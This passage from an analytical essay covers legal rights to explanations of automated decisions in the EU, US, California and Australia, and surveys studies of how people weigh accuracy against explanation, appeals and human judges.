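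### A phone contract for €10 a month

A case over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract settled the dispute about explanations. A phone company in Austria refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of its assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told CK, and lost in 2019. D&B had said that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. It told her nothing more after losing, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that D&B had done enough, so CK had to go to court again.

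The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's account was false. The information D&B had given CK, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment had rated her too risky for €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the data D&B had used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have earned the same value. The expert thought D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

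The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it reached about them. The right is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling is much closer to Goodman and Flaxman's reading than to the reply by Wachter and her co-authors.

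A company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied". If D&B calculated one result by weighting CK's data equally but the phone company received a different one, D&B must explain the difference. The court therefore requires an explanation to be faithful, as well as concise and easy to understand.

The court said that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its system is too complicated. It must describe what it did in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used.

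The court added that the Vienna judges might find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed in the same year that they denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

Such an explanation might not reveal a mistake. Suppose the lender in Dublin makes its decisions automatically, and the applicant's file includes someone else's missed payment. If the lender told her that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan, she would know that the mistake had lost her the loan. But the lender could just as truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan, which wouldn't lead her to the mistake. She would then have to find it in the copy of her data that Article 15 separately entitles her to.

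The opaque lender could also produce this kind of explanation by changing facts on an application and rerunning its network. So the ruling probably doesn't ban models that nobody understands. But a court might want to know more about the "principles" behind a decision than a few such tests would reveal.

D&B's trade secret claim succeeded only in part. Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. CK may never be able to check D&B's explanation herself, but a judge or regulator could check it for her.

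### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Many lenders and employers use a system's output only as advice, so their decisions fall outside Article 22. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers some of these decisions. The person can request an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a refused loan applicant would ask the lender, not the software developer.

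The right applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

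If a loan officer in Dublin saw the score but made the decision herself, she might have to tell the applicant that she had looked harder at the file because of the score and had based her decision on the missed payments. This is the kind of explanation Buijsman recommends. The lender wouldn't have to explain how the network produced the score, and Article 86 doesn't give the applicant a right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

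Article 86 excludes systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, and other EU or national laws can restrict it further. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone refused by software alone would normally use the GDPR. Many patients also have no claim under it. Article 86 doesn't mention Annex I, where the law firm Cobalt lists medical devices, so a hospital wouldn't owe a patient this explanation for a diagnosis made with a program regulated only as a medical device.

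It is not entirely clear whether Article 86 is in force for the systems it covers. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and didn't amend Article 86, so on a simple reading people have had the right it grants since that date.

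But for Annex III systems, the amendment postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027, and one of those sections contains the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that they are not high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet apply. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An applicant refused this winter would have a much safer claim under the GDPR, if it covers her case.

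The delay also affects duties that would make Article 86 easier to use. Developers don't yet have to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, so a lender may not know enough to explain its own decision. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) records a grace period for this requirement. Until that duty applies, someone might have a right to ask about a system without any way of knowing that it exists.

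### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The same duty applies whether a bank manager or a neural network made the decision.

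The reasons can still be very brief. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. She doesn't learn how much each factor counted or how close she came to approval, and she has no right to have a person review the decision.

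Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons in more than one way. It can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The Dublin applicant's missed payments counted heavily against her compared with the average applicant, but not at all compared with a borderline one. The first method would therefore give missed payments as the main reason for the refusal, while the second could give income and leave out missed payments altogether. If one of the missed payments isn't hers, the first notice would lead her to the mistake, but the second might not.

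The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender used. This is easy with a scorecard, but different methods for explaining a neural network often identify different factors as the most important. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a lender isn't excused because its model is too complex to explain. An American lender may have a stronger incentive than a European one to choose a model it understands, because it has to explain large numbers of refusals, not only the few where the applicant makes a formal request.

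### New rules in California and Australia

California's new rules give people more information about the system than US credit law does, but they cover fewer kinds of decision-making. The regulations are effective from 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for that technology, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules.

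Significant decisions include those about jobs, housing, education, lending and health care. A business must tell people before it uses the technology on them, let them opt out, and answer their questions afterwards. Red Clover Advisors' *Navigating New ADMT Requirements in the CCPA Regulations*, a consultancy's guide, says the answer must explain in plain language what the business used the technology for, the logic behind it, the outcome and how it used the output. Some businesses can offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal law, so the rules will probably help job applicants more than borrowers.

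The CPPA has confirmed that these duties cover only decisions made without human involvement. Just having someone click "confirm" doesn't count as involvement. According to *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the person must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who rejects everyone below a certain place on a ranked list wouldn't meet this test. Manatt notes that California's rules are narrower than Colorado's privacy law, which also covers some decisions that people review.

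Australia's duty applies more widely but requires much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must put information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. It therefore covers decisions by a loan officer who relies on a program's score. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty covers new decisions even if the organisation collected the data years ago.

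According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they help with. The duty is only to give notice, and it doesn't entitle anyone to reasons for a particular decision or to a review.

A policy written under the new duty might reveal little about a program like the Australian one that averaged people's yearly income. It could say that the agency uses income records in a program that helps decide whether people have claimed too much. The fruit picker who earned nothing in the second half of the year would learn that a program was involved, but the policy wouldn't have to mention the averaging that caused the mistake.

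Most people wouldn't see the notice anyway. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network, and 74% skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. A published notice can still help journalists and campaigners find organisations that use such programs and ask them how the programs work.

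### What people receive in practice

Explanations that people ask for aren't always much better. In *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Jacob Dexe and colleagues had volunteers ask 26 insurance companies in five European countries how they set premiums, and found shortcomings and omissions in the replies. They suggested that differences between translations of the GDPR could lead companies to interpret their duty differently. The CJEU later considered such differences in CK's case. For example, the English text uses "meaningful", while the Dutch word is closer to "useful" and the Polish one to "important". The court decided that these meanings complement each other, so information should be useful and important as well as easy to understand.

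The study came before that ruling, and companies may give better answers now. But it could show only what the companies sent, and a complete and readable reply can still be false. D&B's account of equal weighting was short and easy to follow. CK could suspect that it was wrong because it came with a good score although she had been turned down, but someone whose false explanation fitted the decision would have had no such clue.

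Regulators can investigate what a person can't see. The largest penalty so far for automated decisions shows that this can be useful but slow. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when their ratings were too low, and permanently closed some accounts if the ratings stayed low. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

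In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automating driver suspensions. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed and that its policies include human reviews.

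The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has ended the practices, so current drivers should already be better off, but it has appealed and there is no final judgment. A driver whom the software wrongly flagged for fraud in 2018 has waited eight years, and the fine does not get him his lost income or an explanation of why the software flagged him.

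## What people choose when process and outcome conflict

An institution that can't explain its most accurate system has to choose between explaining its decisions and making fewer mistakes. None of these laws specifies how many extra mistakes an explanation is worth, but the people affected may have views on that. Researchers have asked small groups to debate the question for days, and thousands of other people to judge short hypothetical cases in a few minutes.

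### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, two juries of 18 members of the public, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers chose jurors to resemble the English population in age, sex, ethnicity and education. The jurors questioned expert witnesses and worked in small groups before voting anonymously on four cases.

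Each case offered the same three systems. System A could explain its reasoning from start to finish but was less accurate than human experts. System B was as accurate as the experts and could show which facts mattered, but not how they mattered. System C was more accurate than the experts and gave almost no explanation.

| Case | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
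| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
| Choosing job candidates | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mostly about the consequences of mistakes. A wrong diagnosis would leave doctors with no sound basis for treatment, and a badly matched kidney might fail when it could have helped someone else. They also thought stroke patients had little need to know how a system reached its diagnosis, since doctors don't normally explain this now. One group compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won".

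Accuracy mattered less to them in recruitment, because they didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job. In Rawls's terms, they seem to have doubted that there was an independent right answer. But an explanation could help a rejected candidate do better next time.

The criminal justice case, which depended partly on whether someone would reoffend, caused the most passionate debate. Some jurors wanted the most accurate system because it would protect the public. Others doubted that software could predict reoffending at all, or thought the data were too subjective for its accuracy to mean much. An explanation could give an offender something specific to work on and help people challenge a biased decision. Fifteen jurors would accept a system that did worse than human experts to get a full explanation.

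Most of these reasons concern what people can do with an explanation. One juror did mention patients' right to know how the system had worked, but the votes are consistent with people valuing knowledge of the process mainly for its uses, which vary with the kind of decision.

Jurors could value explanations and still choose the unexplained system. In the kidney case, 13 jurors said it was at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, yet at least ten of them must have voted for system C, because only three jurors voted against it. Asking people whether they want explanations can therefore mislead if the question doesn't mention lower accuracy. In an earlier survey of 170 doctors, which van der Veer and colleagues discuss, 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

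The choice of witnesses may partly explain the gap between the medical cases and the others. A patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke charity worker spoke about the medical cases, while recruitment staff and criminal justice experts spoke about the others. Jurors heard from someone whose life might depend on a good match, but not from a rejected job candidate or a former offender. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, with Manchester's split evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors choosing system B. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, so the votes don't show what jurors would choose if a real system were only slightly more accurate than one they could understand.

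### Wanting an explanation and giving it up

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the early studies, people didn't have to trade accuracy for explainability. They assumed that various systems were accurate and rated how important it was for each to be explainable, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for a system that reviews parole and 2 for one that organises photographs.

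The researchers then changed the details of a single decision, such as whether a vaccine protected people against a mild flu or a deadly one, and whether there was enough of it for everyone. People rated explanations as more important when the stakes were high and when supplies were short. They cared about explanations at every level of accuracy they considered, from 60% to 90%, though slightly less for the more accurate systems.

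Two later studies asked people to use a slider to choose between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On a scale where zero was the midpoint and negative scores favoured accuracy, the averages were −0.36 and −0.32. People favoured accuracy more strongly when the stakes were high or supplies were short, the same cases in which they had rated explanations most important.

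This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because high stakes can make both accuracy and explanation more valuable while raising the value of accuracy more. Similarly, someone buying a faster car may want both better brakes and better airbags, but will probably choose the brakes if she can afford only one.

The effects were very small, though. In the first study, where each person saw every version of a case, high stakes moved the average answer by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers varied) and scarcity moved it by 0.09. In the second, where 1,344 people each saw only one version, the figures were 0.06 and 0.03. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.06 means that a randomly chosen high-stakes answer would lean further towards accuracy than a randomly chosen low-stakes one about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if stakes had no effect. The overall preference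 for accuracy was larger, but the average answer was still only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a large minority of answers probably favoured explanation.

The slider also made accuracy look better than it might in a real choice. A completely accurate lender that explained nothing would still make the right decisions, but a lender that explained its decisions perfectly and was never accurate would be useless. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may also have made it more attractive. The slider had no error rates on it, so the answers don't measure how many mistakes people would accept in return for an explanation.

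High stakes can't be the whole reason people prefer accuracy, because the jurors took the criminal justice case very seriously and most still chose a system that gave some explanation. They also seem to have cared about whether the system could find a right answer and whether the person affected could use the explanation.

### Whether people value an appeal only for the mistakes it corrects

If people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when there are more mistakes to correct. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this with 1,919 American job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered.

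| Change to the system | Increase in how often people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides with AI's help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human will review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

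The effect of offering an appeal averaged 15.6 points and hardly changed between an error rate of 10% and one of 30%. The results make a change of more than three points unlikely. If correcting wrongful rejections were all that mattered, the effect should have tripled, from about 8 points to about 23. For example, an appeal that corrected half of the wrongful rejections would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lower rate and 15 at the higher rate. The values of an explanation, a bias audit and the option of a human from the start didn't rise with the error rate either.

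This is some of the best evidence that people value procedures for more than the mistakes they correct, because most earlier studies didn't vary accuracy and procedure separately. Wang and colleagues avoid saying why the value stayed the same. People may see an appeal as a sign of respect, whatever the error rate. They may also suspect that a company with a bad system will run a bad appeals process, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

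A simpler explanation is that people added up each system's advantages without considering how those advantages affected each other. The average payment was £0.84, at about £10.22 an hour, so they must have spent about five minutes on the survey. In that time, someone could easily notice that one system had an appeal and fewer errors without asking how many errors the appeal would correct. Telling people how many rejections reviewers usually overturn would make this connection easier to see. If the value people placed on an appeal still didn't depend on the error rate, it would be less likely that they cared only about mistakes.

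### Human judges and AI judges

The job seekers may have preferred a human decision-maker because they believed humans make better decisions, or because they felt that only a person could treat them properly. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) examined both possibilities in two experiments about judges. In the first, 1,710 Americans each read a story in which a man lost a dispute over a $2,500 camera, was refused bail on a drugs charge, or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories also varied in whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the judge's reasoning was easy to follow or too complex to describe simply.

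On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the procedure about 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm made the decision. A hearing raised the rating by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. When the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, the gap between human and AI judges was 0.58 points, and a hearing and understandable reasoning again added about 0.3 each. An AI judge that offered both therefore seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

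Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset the unpopularity of AI judges by giving people more hearings and clearer reasons. But both improved the ratings of human judges by about as much, so the gap would remain if a court offered them with both kinds of judge. The comparison favours AI only where human judges are too busy to hold hearings or give clear reasons.

People saw a point in a hearing before an algorithm, perhaps because they thought it would help the algorithm make a better decision. In the story, John spoke to a computer that wrote down his words, and the hearing gave the algorithm more evidence, which it used to assess his credibility and emotions. A hearing could not improve the infallible oracle's decision.

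The researchers also estimated how much of the gap different beliefs accounted for. The belief that the algorithm was less accurate accounted for 29%, and the belief that it was less thorough for 27%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether he had a chance to speak for only 2%. If these estimates are right, much of the apparent preference about process is a guess about outcomes. But they depend on strong assumptions. The figures would be misleading if, for example, people called the AI judge inaccurate because they already disliked the idea of one.

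### Good results and bad reasons

John lost in every version of the story, which was a sensible design choice because people's opinions of a process depend heavily on whether they like its result. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues studied 329 people who received topics for a university course. The method of assigning topics was identical, but some people believed a lecturer had done it and others believed an AI system had. Their opinions depended on whether the result was favourable, not on who they thought had decided. In a larger experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer and co-authors varied how transparent an AI system was and whether its decisions were favourable. A favourable result was the strongest single predictor of whether people thought the system was fair, trusted it and would use it.

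If a bank surveyed its customers about fairness, their ratings would therefore depend a good deal on whether they had got loans. The ratings might rise if the bank approved more loans, even if its process was no better. A system that discriminated against a small group could also get excellent ratings overall, because most respondents would have benefited from it.

Even so, the process can affect how people respond to a decision that goes against them. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of an issue. Other people can then explore those experiences in a display that also shows how much support a policy is predicted to have. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their preferences, but those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and a better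 understanding of other people's views.

Learning about a process can also make people think less of it. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, asked people to rate the legitimacy of companies' decisions about jobs, insurance claims, playlists and the like, on a scale from −100 to +100. When people knew only the type of decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered the rating by 44 points. In another survey, a right to appeal to a review board raised the rating by eight points more than a simple notice that a computer had made the decision, but an impact assessment did no better than the notice.

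Respondents in other surveys also learned one factor behind the decision, which was the person's online activity, their race or the day of the week. Decisions based on race scored about 40 points lower than those based on online activity. In these surveys, the right to appeal added less than two points, which could easily be chance. The right to appeal seems to make a disappointing decision more acceptable when people know little about the reasons for it, but it doesn't make up for reasons they find outrageous.

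Full disclosure would therefore hurt a company most when its process was worst. A lender whose model relied on postcodes would do better in a survey if it promised an appeal and didn't mention the postcodes. So when an explanation increases trust, we need to know whether it was true and what it left out.

### When an explanation stops people appealing

In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study of how explanations affect people who lose in court. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the study, researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

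Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable (cognitive trust) from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Emotional confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, people were about neutral on reliability and still leaned towards appealing.

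The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This fits Meyerson and Mackenzie's relational view of procedure. But a court can make people feel respected without treating them correctly, and the study can't show whether those who decided not to appeal were right, because the ruling was imaginary and there was no fact about whether it was a mistake.

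A general explanation of how an AI system works reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for an explanation of the recommendation itself. A person can learn very little from the general explanation about whether her own ruling was correct, so most of the effect didn't depend on learning anything about her own case.

Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. The table shows how two explanations could reduce appeals by the same amount but have opposite effects on justice.

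| | No explanation | Soothing explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the 100 people wrongly treated | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| Appeals by the 900 people correctly treated | 540 | 405 | 370 |
| Total appeals | 600 | 450 | 450 |

The soothing explanation makes everyone a quarter less likely to appeal, so 15 people who would have challenged a mistake now accept it. The informative explanation helps people recognise whether they have a case, so 20 more mistakes reach an appeal court. A court that counted only its appeals would think the two explanations were equally good. It might well do this, since a review reported in Jones (2026), *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, found that the justice system measures how much AI improves efficiency, but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems.

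An experiment could separate the two effects if the researchers knew which decisions were wrong. They could pay 2,000 people to transcribe old letters, and let an AI system decide whose work was accurate enough to earn a £10 bonus. The system would wrongly refuse some of them. Everyone it refused would get, at random, one of four things: no explanation, a general description of the system, a faithful explanation of their own result, or a plausible false one. They could then pay £1 for a person to check their work, and would get the £1 back with the bonus if the system had been wrong. The researchers would calculate, for each kind of explanation,

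appeal rate of people wrongly refused − appeal rate of people correctly refused

In the court example, this difference is zero with no explanation or a soothing one, and about 39 percentage points with an informative one. If the false explanation increased trust as much as the faithful one, the increase would not show that people had learned anything true. Choices involving real money would also be more informative than imagined ones, although £10 matters far less than a prison sentence. The researchers would have to pay everyone the bonus they had earned after the experiment ended.

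The same experiment could test whether people want to understand the process for its own sake. The researchers would tell some of those refused that the result was final and that there would be no more work, and offer them an explanation for 20p. Anyone who bought it couldn't be hoping to appeal or to do better next time. Some buyers might just be curious, but if nobody paid, that would weaken the claim that most people care about understanding a decision they can't change.

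### What preferences can show about rights

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude from the juries that a right to an explanation in every case might not match what citizens want or what is best for them. They also conclude that policymakers should consider different rules for different fields. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees information rights, and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the juries in their guidance for British organisations.

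That is a reasonable use of the votes, but a vote can't settle who has a right to what. If the residents of a street voted 33 to 3 to let the police search every house, the three who voted against could still object to a search of their own homes. Similarly, the 33 jurors who preferred the unexplained system for kidney transplants could give up their own claim to an explanation, but not another patient's.

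People's preferences also depend on what they are used to. The jurors noticed that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnose strokes, and took this as a reason not to ask a machine for an explanation. It could equally be a reason to expect more from doctors. Ceva's objection to judging procedures by people's feelings applies here too, because people who have never received an explanation may not miss one.

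The votes are more relevant to whether a right to explanation is too burdensome. Vredenburgh's argument requires that nobody could reasonably reject the burden of providing explanations. Almost everyone who spent days on the question thought explanations were not worth worse kidney matches, which is some evidence that the burden is too great. But this counts only against explaining individual matches when doing so makes the matching less accurate. A hospital could use system C and still publish what the system aims for, how its developers tested it, and whether it favours the sickest patients or those who would gain the most years.

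The jurors' reasons may be more useful than their totals, because we can judge a reason without knowing how many people shared it. A patient whose body rejects a badly matched kidney seems to have a stronger complaint than one who gets a good kidney and never learns why. But the comparison with a lottery covers only patients who get a kidney. A patient who has waited for years while others received kidneys has more reason to ask how the system works, and she may need to find out whether it is still using an old test result.
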